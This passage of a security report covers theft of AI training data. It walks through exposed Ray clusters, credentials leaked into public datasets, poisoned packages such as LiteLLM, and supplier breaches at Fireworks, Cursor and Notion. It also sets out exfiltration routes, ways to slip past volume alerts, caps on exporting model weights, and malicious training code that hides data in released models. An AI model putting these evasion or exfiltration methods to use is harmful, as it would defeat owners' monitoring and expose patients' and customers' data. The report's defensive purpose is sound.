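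Oligo objected that the dispute itself endangered users. CVE marks the entry as "disputed", and many scanning programs skip disputed entries, so a team could get a clean scan and never learn that its cluster was open. Oligo also found that industry experts it consulted had not heard of the job interface. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anyscale sells hosted Ray clusters with a login and Oligo sells a product that detects attacks on clusters that have no login.

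Since version 2.52.0, Anyscale has let owners require a secret token from anyone who uses Ray's control panel or job interface, but the check is off by default. A new CVE entry listed that default as a separate vulnerability. The organisation that issued the entry withdrew it at MITRE's request, because it was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the original entry, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). The original entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, is still disputed and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software.

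Anyscale is right about a Ray cluster on a properly isolated network, but its advice has not kept clusters off the public internet, and the number of open servers rose more than tenfold in under two years. Honeypots and Ray's growing popularity explain some of that increase, but requiring a login by default would still have kept out strangers, who now need only a connection. It might also have broken existing setups, which according to Oligo was one of Anyscale's reasons for postponing it.

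An owner can protect a cluster without settling the argument. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend a firewall around the cluster and, if people must reach the control panel from outside, a proxy in front of it that checks who they are. The token is a sensible addition for anyone on a recent version, because having both protects the cluster if the firewall is misconfigured or the token is stolen.

### Scanning for open stores

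Security researchers found several of these stores by scanning the internet, and attackers can do the same. UpGuard's *The State of AI Data Leaks* reports more than 600 AI systems that their owners had configured for public access. Owners who scan their own systems have an advantage because they know which ones should be private. They have to scan continuously, because one policy change can open a bucket that passed the previous day's check.

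An exposure can also remain after a scan detects it. Microsoft searches all its public code repositories for leaked credentials, and its system had detected the same signed link that Wiz later reported, but wrongly marked it as a false positive. Microsoft says it has corrected the cause, and it has extended its scanning on GitHub to cover any Azure link that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long.

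Each type of scan misses some exposures. A check of storage settings will pass a private account even if a link that gives access to all of it is circulating on the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz warn that scanners that look for faulty code or settings will miss attacks on Ray, because running submitted code is its normal function. Trying to connect from outside the network would reveal an open database or Ray cluster, but only at addresses the owner remembers to test. The owner may overlook a machine that an engineer set up for a single experiment.

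Outside researchers find some of the open stores that owners miss, but a store stays open until its owner acts. After the first warning, Microsoft took two days to close its exposure, Veritone six days and WotNot more than two months. Reports can also arrive without proof, leaving the owner to find out what a link opens. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* covers other over-permissive signed links at Microsoft. It includes Microsoft's advice that researchers may report a suspicious link without trying it, since using one to read other people's data breaks the rules of its bounty programme.

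## Stores opened with stolen credentials or compromised software

Closing a bucket to the public doesn't protect it from someone who holds a working credential. If a thief copies the key that the X-ray firm's training job uses and requests a scan, the request looks like ordinary work and passes the same checks as the job's own requests, so the store returns the scan.

In October 2026, an intruder used an outside provider's stolen credentials to enter a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for the provider's work, and reached images of driver's licences and the personal details of 149,346 people. Uber said its cloud security team got no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials" (Delgado, 2026, *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*). Uber has not described the images as training data, but training data stored in the same way would have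 been just as exposed.

Credentials issued to programs are especially easy to reuse. A company can ask employees for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, but an overnight training job can't supply one, so its key is usually enough to get in. Unless the owner has added a network rule or an expiry date, the key works from any computer until somebody cancels it.

### Keys left in source code

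A script needs a credential to read a bucket, and the quickest way for a programmer to provide one is to paste a key into the code. Everyone who can read the code then has the key. Deleting it later may not help, because version control systems keep earlier versions. NVIDIA warns developers that leaks become much more likely when people put credentials in code. A credential can leak through an accidental upload, an old version or a log.

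Clearview AI, whose facial recognition software relies on photographs the company scraped from social media, exposed its storage in 2020. Mossab Hussein of SpiderSilk, a Dubai security firm, found the server that held Clearview's source code. The server required a password, but a wrong setting let anyone register as a new user, according to a copy of TechCrunch's report on the BreachExchange mailing list. The code contained keys to Clearview's storage buckets, so anyone who registered could open the buckets too.

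The buckets held copies of Clearview's apps, including unreleased versions. Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview’s facial recognition AI software* reports that one bucket also held 70,000 videos from a prototype security camera in a residential building. Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said the incident exposed no personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers, according to IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI’s internal data*. His claim is hard to reconcile with the videos unless nobody in them was recognisable.

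The case is an exposure, since there is no report that anyone besides the researchers opened the buckets. MITRE treats the videos as possible training data, but the news reports describe them only as footage from the camera. The buckets' own settings may have been sound, because the fault was on a different server.

### Keys inside published datasets

Dataset makers collect web pages and code in bulk, along with any keys in them. A public training dataset can therefore contain credentials for other people's private stores.

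In 2026, Truffle Security, which makes a tool called TruffleHog for finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a total of 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files. It found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*).

Many strings that look like working keys are not, such as invented examples in programming tutorials and keys in old code that the owner cancelled years ago. TruffleHog looks for strings in the format of a known type of credential, then checks with the service concerned whether they still work. It checked Amazon keys by asking AWS to identify each key's owner. To estimate what a key could open, the researchers looked only at metadata, such as the total size of a database or bucket. They did not read database records, list the files in a bucket or download anything.

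| Type of credential | Working keys | What they opened |
|---|---|---|
| Database logins | 8,594 | Databases totalling 3.5 TB, the largest 617.7 GB |
| Google Cloud service keys | 8,557 | 3,811 projects; 1,926 of the keys had administrator access to Firebase |
| Slack and Mailgun keys | 5,885 | Company messaging and email services |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | Buckets totalling at least 185 TB, for the 907 keys that could list buckets |
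| GitHub tokens | 349 | Code repositories, with full permission to change them for 223 of the tokens |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Packaged software, which the holder could replace |

These types account for only about an eighth of the 221,303 credentials, so the total is a poor measure of how many private stores were open. Only about a quarter of the AWS keys could list buckets. That share slightly understates the danger, because a key without permission to list files may still open a file whose name the thief knows.

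Many of the databases seemed to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and the median MongoDB database held 2.8 MB. But one credential gave access to 393 GB of personal information, which Truffle estimates covered about 300 million people, or about 3.7% of the world's population.

The keys could reach 51.7 TB of data in buckets whose owners had blocked public access. That setting, described in the previous section, stops anonymous requests but not requests made with a working key. Ayrey's finding is an exposure of private storage in general, and he doesn't report any training datasets in these buckets. The bucket names suggested backups, invoices and customer records, but the researchers did not look inside.

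Truffle sells protection against leaked credentials, which gives it a reason to publicise large numbers. But its test is sound, since a key that the service accepts is a real key. In an earlier scan, the company found nearly 12,000 working credentials in 400 TB of web pages that Common Crawl archived in December 2024, according to ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found in a popular AI training dataset*. Both scans found about 30 per terabyte, although the datasets on Hugging Face probably include some of the same pages.

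One of the leaked keys belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Somebody had pasted code containing it into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Other people copied that collection, so the key appeared in about 18 places. The company couldn't have deleted every copy, so its only reliable remedy was to revoke the key.

### Infected packages

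Most software includes packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish for anyone to use. A package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that includes it, so if an attacker slips harmful code into a popular package, that code can read the keys on each machine that runs it and send them to the attacker.

In March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP put harmful code in LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI services. Developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. The code collected credentials and was designed to spread widely, and it remained available for some hours before it was discovered and removed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

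The extortion group Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken as much as 4 TB from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack data and internal support tickets, along with two videos that purportedly showed Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. The samples make it likely that Lapsus$ had some internal material, but they can't confirm how much it took. Nolan doesn't describe any of the samples as a customer's dataset.

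It is also unclear how Lapsus$ obtained the files. TeamPCP may have passed on credentials that it collected through LiteLLM, since researchers at Wiz believed the two groups had recently begun to collaborate. Mercor did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the claims by Lapsus$, so the 4 TB figure comes only from the attackers, and reports that the files included customers' datasets remain unconfirmed.

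Meta paused its work with Mercor anyway, and lawsuits followed. A customer in Meta's position can't wait for certainty, because it would hand over more data while it waited.

Suno, which makes an AI music generator, suffered a breach in November 2025 that became public only in July 2026. The hacker claimed to have used an employee's credentials after getting in through Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages and steals developers' credentials. The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno's AI music was really built* contrasts this account with Suno's description of the incident as "limited" and "quickly contained".

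The hacker gave 404 Media source code that appears to date from 2023 and 2024. Comments in the code list nine collections of audio and their lengths, according to the outlet's article *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. The two largest came from YouTube Music and ran to 152,162 and 113,879 hours. The nine total about 382,000 hours, though some may overlap.

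404 Media reports that this leak included code and notes about the training recordings, but does not report that the hacker copied the recordings themselves. The code and notes may be nearly as useful as the recordings to the record companies that have sued Suno. Suno had already admitted in court to training on tens of millions of recordings, and the code shows which websites some of them came from.

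Suno has confirmed the breach but said that the exposed code was outdated. Holt (2026), in *A hacker accessed Suno source code that reportedly details how the company*, also quotes its statement that "no sensitive personal information was compromised". That is difficult to accept given *Suno Data Breach* by Have I Been Pwned, a service that lets people check whether their details have leaked. It counted more than 55 million email addresses in the stolen data, and tens of thousands of purchase records with names, home addresses and partial card details. The hacker had spoken of hundreds of thousands of customers, which was too low.

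### Suppliers and the companies that host them

A supplier that trains or runs models may hold its customers' data on its own machines, along with keys to storage that the customers run elsewhere. A thief who breaks into the supplier can take the data and use the keys. Fireworks, a supplier with more than 10,000 customers, suffered two such breaches in October 2026.

On 6 October, Fireworks found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder reached settings used in customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. The settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

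The other breach came through the cloud provider hosting Fireworks' development machines. Criminals attacked the provider on 23 October, and the next day an intruder ran an unauthorised program on the Fireworks machines, which affected more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks has not confirmed that number.

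Fireworks first said it had found no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' datasets, training data or models. A month later, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks, it said that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete models in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the data as fragments of datasets. Claims Journal links the datasets to the early October breach, but Greig mentions them after describing the later one, so either intruder, or both, may have reached them. The size and contents of the datasets aren't public.

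Cursor, a Fireworks customer that makes an AI tool for programmers, has given a fuller account. It had issued Fireworks a key to a storage bucket. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that an attacker obtained the key through Fireworks and used it to copy agent traces from the bucket. These traces are records of coding sessions with Cursor's AI, mostly from 2025. All came from users who had not turned on the tool's privacy mode, and Cursor was permitted to train models on them.

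Cursor's statement confirms the theft, but it is less clear whether the traces count as a training dataset. Cursor shared them with a company it used for both training and inference, but describes the bucket as storage for "historical offline analysis". At the least, they were material that a developer had collected and could train on. Cursor hasn't published their size in gigabytes, but says they came from fewer than 0.05% of users.

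A few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to enter some of the online tools Cursor's staff used, which the original key could not open, and found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials there. On 29 October, the attacker used one of those credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

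Notion, which makes workplace software, also had data exposed through Fireworks. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Uber's breach may be part of the same series. David writes that Uber traces it to Fireworks, but Delgado reports that Uber has not confirmed the provider's name. David also cautions that none of the companies' statements establishes that a single intrusion caused all these losses.

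Hugging Face discovered an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" but does not say whether the intruder copied them.

### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

An owner can replace permanent keys with short-lived tokens. When a training job starts, it authenticates to the cloud provider, for example through the identity of the machine it runs on, and receives a token that expires after perhaps an hour. The job requests a new token when the old one expires. Nobody has to paste a key into the code, and a token that ended up in a public dataset would probably have expired before anyone found it.

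Short-lived tokens give much less protection against an infected package. The package runs inside the job, so it can take each new token as it arrives or read the data itself. One token may also be enough if the thief can copy the files before it expires. Some outside tools accept only permanent keys, which the owner then has to replace regularly by hand.

Least privilege means giving each credential only the permissions that its task requires. The X-ray firm's labelling tool might be allowed to read this month's images but not last year's or the billing records. Fireworks' key to Cursor's bucket was read-only, so the attacker could not use it to alter or delete the traces, but could still copy them because copying a file requires only permission to read it.

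The main weakness of least privilege for training data is that a training job needs to read the entire dataset, so even the narrowest workable permission lets a thief copy all of it. Least privilege is more useful for people and programs that need only part of the data. For example, an annotator who marks 200 scans a day does not need a credential that opens two million.

The firm can also keep its datasets in a separate cloud account. A requester from another AWS account normally needs permission from both accounts, so a key stolen from the firm's website wouldn't give access to the scans unless somebody had deliberately connected the two. Uber's arrangement was partly like this. Uber had built a separate environment for its provider, and says that the stolen credentials gave no access to its other systems. The credentials still gave access to everything inside that environment.

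Separation also fails if one account contains credentials for another. Cursor's traces were in a bucket set aside for sharing, but the credentials in them gave access to other systems. An owner therefore has to remove credentials as well as personal information from a dataset before sharing it.

Network rules that reject a stolen key sent from an unlisted address would have helped in some of these cases. Cursor has extended such rules across its service providers where it can. These rules do less against an intruder already on an approved machine, as happened at Fireworks on 24 October.

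### Scanning for secrets and pinning packages

Secret scanning searches code and other files for anything that looks like a credential. It is best done before a programmer's changes leave their computer, and NVIDIA recommends automatic checks at that point. Scanning files that are already public can't keep a credential secret, but it can still alert the owner to cancel it.

Scanners work well on keys with a recognisable format. An ordinary password has none, so a scanner may miss it or raise so many false alarms that people stop reading them. Somebody must also act on each finding. Hugging Face has built TruffleHog's scanning into its platform, yet Truffle's own scan still found more than 200,000 working credentials there. Many probably came from web pages and code that other people wrote. A dataset's publisher can remove such a key from its copy but cannot cancel it.

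Package pinning defends against attacks like the one on LiteLLM. Many projects automatically install the latest version of each package they use. A project that pins its packages names an exact version of each, and ideally also records a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The installer then rejects any file with a different fingerprint. A company that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM, and didn't update during the hours when the harmful one was available, would not have installed it. Projects also have to pin the packages that LiteLLM depends on, since an attacker could infect any of them.

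No one can keep the same versions forever, because old packages have security flaws that later versions fix. But each update can install something harmful, and a pin then keeps the harmful version in place. One partial solution is to wait several days before adopting a new version, except for urgent fixes. This delay would have been enough in the LiteLLM case, but it wouldn't help against harmful code that went unnoticed for months.

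### Agreements with data suppliers

The measures above cover systems that the dataset's owner controls. If a contractor labels the scans or a platform trains the model, the owner can only ask for similar measures in a contract. The contract can limit who may open the data and which other companies may host it, set a date for deleting it, and require the supplier to report a breach quickly.

Customers benefit from prompt notice of a breach. According to David's timeline, an intruder used the stolen credentials to reach Uber's data on 7 October. Uber's provider reported the theft on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Fireworks notified Notion on 2 November, nine days after the breach of the development machines. Notion learned only on 6 November that the intruders might have reached its customers' data, by which time a thief could have copied almost anything. A contractual deadline might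 have led Fireworks to warn Notion sooner, but only if Fireworks already knew which customers' data the intruder had reached.

Promises about deletion can also cover less than a customer assumes. Fireworks offers "zero data retention", meaning it doesn't keep the requests customers send to models or the answers they get back. 杨 reports that Fireworks found no evidence that this traffic leaked. But the platform has to store an uploaded training dataset at least until the training job ends, and the intruder reached some of these datasets. After the breaches, Fireworks temporarily stopped letting customers upload and download datasets themselves.

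Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. Meta could stop sending work to Mercor, and a threat like that might persuade a supplier to accept strict terms in advance. A small firm that is one of 10,000 customers will probably have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. Even if a company wins compensation in court, it can't make the thief give up the copied data.

Where the data is stored affects how a customer can cut off access to it. Cursor kept its traces in its own bucket and gave Fireworks a key, so Cursor could shut off access by cancelling the key. Notion's data was in Fireworks' systems, so Notion had to disconnect from Fireworks and delete the data there. The X-ray firm could, like Cursor, keep the scans in its own storage and give annotators only short-lived signed links. For suppliers that need their own copy, Delgado advises providing only the data the job requires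 and deleting stored copies once the work is done.

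## Moving a large dataset out, and limits on outbound transfer

A thief who can access stored training data still has to copy it elsewhere, and the dataset is often large enough for this to take hours or days. Restricting where data can go, or how much can leave, may stop the theft even if the thief has a valid credential. The right restriction depends on which networks the data crosses.

### Routes out of a store

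MITRE ATT&CK sorts exfiltration techniques mainly by the channel an attacker uses. A thief can move a dataset out of an object store by downloading it directly, by copying it to another account on the same cloud service, or by sending it through a compromised machine.

Direct download is the simplest method. The thief runs an ordinary storage program, uses a stolen credential or a signed link, and receives the files over the internet. MITRE covers this under T1048, "Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol". The data goes from the cloud provider's network to the thief's computer without entering the owner's network. If someone took the X-ray firm's scans this way, only the store's own checks could prevent the download, because the traffic would never reach the firm's office firewall.

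Copying between accounts is T1537, "Transfer Data to Cloud Account". The thief opens an account with the owner's cloud provider and has the provider copy the files into it. The technique also includes sharing, syncing and making backups, so a thief could share a backup of a training machine's disk instead of copying files from the bucket. The data stays inside the provider's network, so equipment that monitors the owner's internet traffic doesn't record the transfer. The thief can later download the copy from an account the owner doesn't control.

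On the remaining route, the thief controls a machine that already has permission to read the dataset, such as a training server or an engineer's laptop. The machine reads the files from the store, as it does in normal work, and then sends them out. ATT&CK's techniques for this last step include sending data over the connection the thief already uses to control the machine (T1041), over a different protocol (T1048), or to a legitimate web service such as cloud storage (T1567.002). MITRE lists the Shai-Hulud worm and a credential-stealing program from TeamPCP under T1041.

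Outbound filters have the most effect on this last route because it is the only one that crosses a network the owner manages, whether in an office or rented in the cloud. A thief with physical access could also copy files to a removable drive without using any network, so the owner has to disable the machine's ports or control who enters the room.

### What defenders can observe

In 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a framework describing 16 legitimate tools that can move stolen data. Some come with the operating system, such as PowerShell. Others are programs that companies install, such as rclone, which synchronises files with cloud storage. The rest are clients for cloud storage, including AWS's command-line tool. Engineers use many of these tools to move datasets every day, so an alert triggered by the tool alone would mostly flag legitimate work.

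Network records are not much more helpful. Talos found that the tools produce very similar traffic, typically a long encrypted connection on a standard port with a steady upload to a large cloud provider. A nightly backup looks the same. The provider's addresses don't identify the thief either, because all its customers share them. Many detection systems also exempt the big cloud providers to avoid false alarms, so they are unlikely to flag stolen data uploaded to one of them.

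The machine that runs the tool can hold better evidence. Talos recommends checking which program started the tool, whether it ran unattended, and whether commands typical of one tool appear under another program's name. Attackers have renamed rclone and placed it in trusted folders, but a renamed copy may still leave rclone's usual configuration files. A transfer with PowerShell can run almost entirely in memory, so investigators may find nothing unless the company was logging programs and scripts as they ran.

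Cloud records can show who owns the destination bucket and whether the account that started the transfer normally uses that bucket. Talos concludes that reliable detection needs evidence from the machine, the network and the cloud. In a direct download, however, the tool runs on the thief's own computer and the traffic bypasses the owner's network, so the owner has only the cloud records. These are useful only if the owner has switched on the data-access log.

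Some thieves don't try to hide the transfer. Talos reports that in some ransomware incidents, attackers used trusted tools to send out large amounts of data at once and relied on nobody checking.

### How long a transfer takes

The minimum time for a transfer is

t = 8S / (uB)

where t is the time in seconds, S is the size of the data in bytes, B is the speed of the link in bits per second, and u is the fraction of that speed the transfer can use. The 8 converts bytes to bits. In practice u is below 1, because other traffic shares the link and because slow disks or millions of small files hold the transfer back.

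The table applies the formula to data sizes from incidents in earlier sections, with u = 1 and a link of 1 gigabit per second. The last column assumes that the owner caps outbound data at 100 GB a day. The 4 TB figure is an attacker's claim and the others are amounts of exposed data, so none comes from a confirmed theft.

| Data | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive on an open Ray server | 240 GB | 32 minutes | 2.4 days |
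| Files that Lapsus$ claims to have taken from Mercor | 4 TB | 8.9 hours | 40 days |
| 302.ai's public bucket | 22.7 TB | 2.1 days | 227 days |
| Storage opened by Microsoft's signed link | 38 TB | 3.5 days | 380 days |

Without a cap, a thief could take 4 TB overnight and 38 TB over a long weekend. If only half the link were available, the times in the third column would double. A cap of 100 GB a day averages about 9.3 megabits per second, less than 1% of the link.

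The owner's link matters only when the data passes through the owner's network. For a direct download, B depends on the provider's connection and the thief's. The thief can rent several machines and divide the files among them. Ten machines, each with a 1 Gbps connection, would download 4 TB in about 53 minutes. For a copy between accounts, B is the speed of the provider's internal network, which the owner can't reduce.

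A thief can also reduce S. According to ATT&CK, attackers often compress data before sending it. Compression shrinks text well but does little for most photographs, audio and video, which are already compressed. Shrinking 4 TB of chat logs to a quarter of their size would cut the 40 days under the cap to 10. The thief may also want only part of the dataset, such as the radiologists' reports at the X-ray firm, which would take up a tiny fraction of the space of the scans.

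### Lists of allowed destinations

A firewall or proxy can block all outbound connections except those to listed destinations. This is most useful against a compromised machine that tries to send data to the attacker's own server. TeamPCP's program, for example, sent stolen data to addresses that slightly misspelled real companies' names. Someone skimming a log might miss the misspelling, but a list of exact addresses would exclude the misspelled ones.

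The list is much weaker if it includes a cloud storage service. A training machine has to reach the service to read its data, and the thief may have a bucket there under the same address. MITRE's entry for T1041 includes several malicious programs that sent data to OneDrive or Dropbox, which many companies allow. Filters that inspect the contents of uploads can help with careless transfers, but they can detect little if the thief encrypts the files first.

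Short lists of allowed destinations are practical for training machines, which need few of them. They are harder to maintain for engineers' laptops, because engineers browse the web and try new tools. These lists have no effect on direct downloads or copies between accounts, because neither passes through the owner's firewall. For those routes, MITRE recommends network rules on the store itself.

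### Private network endpoints

Adding a private endpoint to the store doesn't block outside access by itself, because the store's public address may still work. The owner also has to make the store refuse requests that don't come through the endpoint. A thief outside the network then can't download the data directly, even with a stolen key.

This makes access harder for outsiders with legitimate work to do. If the X-ray firm's annotators open scans from home through signed links, those links will stop working unless the annotators first connect to the firm's network. The firm could instead keep a separate bucket for them that holds only the current batch of scans.

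When someone copies data between accounts, the storage service can check where the copy request came from. This check blocks a request from the thief's computer but allows one from a compromised machine on the owner's network, even though the data never passes through that machine.

On AWS, the owner can also attach a policy to the endpoint that lists the buckets people may reach through it. A compromised training machine could then read the firm's bucket but not upload to the thief's, even with the thief's credentials. The policy covers only traffic through the endpoint, so the owner must also block the machine's ordinary internet connection or restrict it to a list of allowed destinations.

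### Policies on outside accounts

Cloud providers let a company group its accounts into an organisation and set rules for all of them. One rule blocks requests to the company's buckets from identities outside the organisation. It still applies if an administrator later gives an outside account access by mistake, or if an intruder does so deliberately. Another rule prevents the company's own identities from writing to storage outside the organisation, so a thief can't use a stolen key to copy the dataset into an outside bucket.

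Together these rules are the best defence against copying between accounts. They also need to cover shared backups and disk images, which often have their own sharing settings.

The rules don't stop a direct download with a stolen key, because the key belongs to the company and the thief needs no other account to save the files to a computer. On a compromised machine, the rules stop the thief from uploading with the company's identity, but the thief can still log in to an outside bucket with a different one. Preventing this requires the endpoint policy described above.

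Most companies will need exceptions, such as one for a contractor that trains models in its own account. Limiting an exception to one named account and one bucket is much safer than allowing any outside account, but data can still leave through the contractor.

The controls leave different gaps, so the owner should test them together. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes a control from the US standards agency NIST that requires regular exfiltration tests. The X-ray firm could try to move a harmless dummy file out by each route. This would quickly show, for example, whether the training machines can still reach any bucket in the world.

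### Volume caps and alerts

A cap stops outbound transfers once they reach a set amount or speed, without having to recognise the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it over the network, whatever method they used. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody notices the attempt.

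The cap has to cover every connection out of the protected area. A thief using a compromised machine can then send out only the permitted amount. A cap that applies only to the owner's network doesn't limit direct downloads or copies between accounts. Object stores are designed to deliver data as fast as customers request it, and they generally don't offer a daily limit for a bucket. An owner who wants one has to route all reads through a private endpoint or gateway and count the data there.

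An alert lets the transfer continue but warns somebody that it is unusually large. According to ATT&CK, a thief can avoid triggering it by sending the data in small pieces (T1030) or scheduling transfers to blend in with normal traffic (T1029). If the alert is set at 100 GB a day and the thief takes 50 GB a day, 4 TB will leave in 80 days without setting it off. Talos therefore recommends adding up transfers over long periods and comparing the total with normal use.

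Some owners rely on their cloud bill to detect theft, since providers charge for data that leaves their network. The bill may reveal a large direct download, though perhaps only after it has finished. It's a poor way to detect copying between accounts in the same region, because providers often don't charge for those transfers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests other limits for servers that run models, such as allowing outgoing data only in certain formats and requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request. The second limit would prevent a compromised model server from starting a transfer on its own, but it would not further protect an object store, which already sends data only in reply to requests.

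### Why caps suit model weights better than datasets

Most work on outbound caps is about protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In May 2025, Anthropic listed controls on outbound bandwidth among the measures protecting its weights. The weights of a large model can take up terabytes, while the answers it sends to users are mostly text. A developer can therefore set a cap that leaves plenty of room for answers but is far too low for stealing the weights quickly. According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, the main constraint is that the cap can't be lower than the amount of data customers need to receive.

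*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, sets out limits on outbound transfer. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states. At SL3, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. One permitted arrangement lets researchers run any code on the weights, provided that the total output stays below about 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware limits all outbound connections to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. At SL5, generally no more than 50 GB a month may leave an isolated network.

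These limits are workable because people can use a model without copying its weights. A user needs the answer, and a researcher often needs only a few measurements. RAND cites this as a reason weights are easier to protect than training data. It also notes that developers often scrape or buy their training data, so they don't control it exclusively. That wouldn't apply to the X-ray firm, whose scans come from hospitals under contract.

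Suppose the firm has two million scans of 10 MB each, or 20 TB. A training job typically reads the whole dataset several times, and each full reading is called an epoch. Ten epochs require 200 TB of reads unless the training machine keeps its own copy. If the firm caps transfers from the bucket to the training machine, the cap must allow at least 20 TB per training run, which is enough for a thief who controls the machine to copy the whole dataset.

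The firm could put the cap around both the bucket and the training machines, so that training reads don't count towards it. For model weights, Thiergart and colleagues recommend putting systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area. This would work for a dataset too, as long as everything that uses the raw data is inside. Training results, such as accuracy figures, are small. Any larger transfer would need separate approval, and Thiergart and colleagues would send it on encrypted physical media.

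But people outside the protected area also need the scans. RAND's 1% limit would allow out 20,000 scans a year, or about 55 a day, while a single annotator may need 200 a day. Even the 5% limit would supply enough scans for only two full-time annotators. The firm could bring the annotators inside, but it would then have to provide secure workplaces or remote screens that show the images without sending the files. Someone could still photograph a screen, but copying all two million scans that way would be noticed.

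A separate cap for each annotator would be more practical. An annotator limited to 200 scans a day would need more than 27 years to copy the dataset. But labelling requires somebody to open every scan, and 50 annotators working at that limit would open all two million in 200 working days. A thief with all 50 accounts could copy everything at the normal pace of work. Similarly, RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each of perhaps 50 researcher accounts, which adds up to 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. Individual quotas therefore also need a limit on their total.

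Partial theft is also more serious for a dataset than for model weights. RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be much use to a thief, though it warns that a quarter of them might be. But 1% of the X-ray dataset is 20,000 complete scans, each of a real patient and usable for training. A transfer cap that prevents theft of the whole dataset can therefore still allow a serious breach.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that developers can protect weights by compressing a model's text answers heavily and then lowering the cap on outbound data, because weights are much harder to compress than text. This advantage disappears if the thief wants a text dataset, because the thief can compress the stolen files about as well as the developer can compress the legitimate answers.

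Even for weights, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about limiting output. Some considered it extremely useful and possible without much inconvenience, while others thought it didn't work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. The disruption would usually be worse for datasets, because more people and programs need to read the protected files in full. In a 2026 follow-up, RAND notes that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers. To do the same with a dataset, the developer would first have to find and remove the copies in labelling tools, on laptops and in backups.

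Outbound caps are still worthwhile for a dataset that has stopped changing. After labelling ends, the X-ray firm could move the finished version and its training machines behind a tight cap, then delete the other copies. An archived dataset that nobody is training on needs almost no outbound traffic, so it can have a stricter cap than a model in daily use.

### Training data hidden in a released model

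A closed training environment usually has to let the finished model out. Hospitals and research institutes sometimes let outsiders train on sensitive data on the condition that they take away only the model. Malicious training code can hide some of the data in the model's weights. The data then leaves in a file the owner has approved, so a list of allowed destinations or a volume cap won't stop it.

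Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov demonstrated this in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), using code that had no outside connection during training. One of their models, a text classifier, leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. Withholding the weights reduced the leak but did not end it. The researchers still reconstructed 17 complete photographs of faces by querying another model, which gave only one of two answers each time.

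Unlike the attacks on ordinary models described at the start of the report, this one involves somebody deliberately altering the training process. The model's size limits how much data can leave. A 50 MB file can't hold a 20 TB dataset, so a small model is poorly suited to bulk theft, but it could still carry the records of identifiable patients.

In *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025) at the French institute Inria tested a defence for medical images. They briefly retrained each model just before release, changing the layers that first process an image much more than the later layers, to damage hidden data while keeping the model useful for its task.

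They tried this against two published attacks, taking at most 1,000 images from each model. The table shows the results for one of the attacks. Similarity measures how closely the recovered images match the originals, and 100% means they are identical. Performance is the AUC, which measures how well the model separates cases with a condition from those without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

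| Dataset | Similarity before and after | Performance before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST (skin) | 95.6% → 11.5% | 88.1% → 87.8% |
| ChestMNIST (chest X-rays) | 85.4% → 20.7% | 67.9% → 74.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 71.2% → 13.3% | 49.7% → 66.2% |

The defence ruined the hidden images in all three datasets. Performance improved on the chest X-rays because the attack had made those models worse and the retraining repaired some of the damage. By another measure, the share of correct labels, the MIMIC-CXR model fell from 64.6% to 55.3%.

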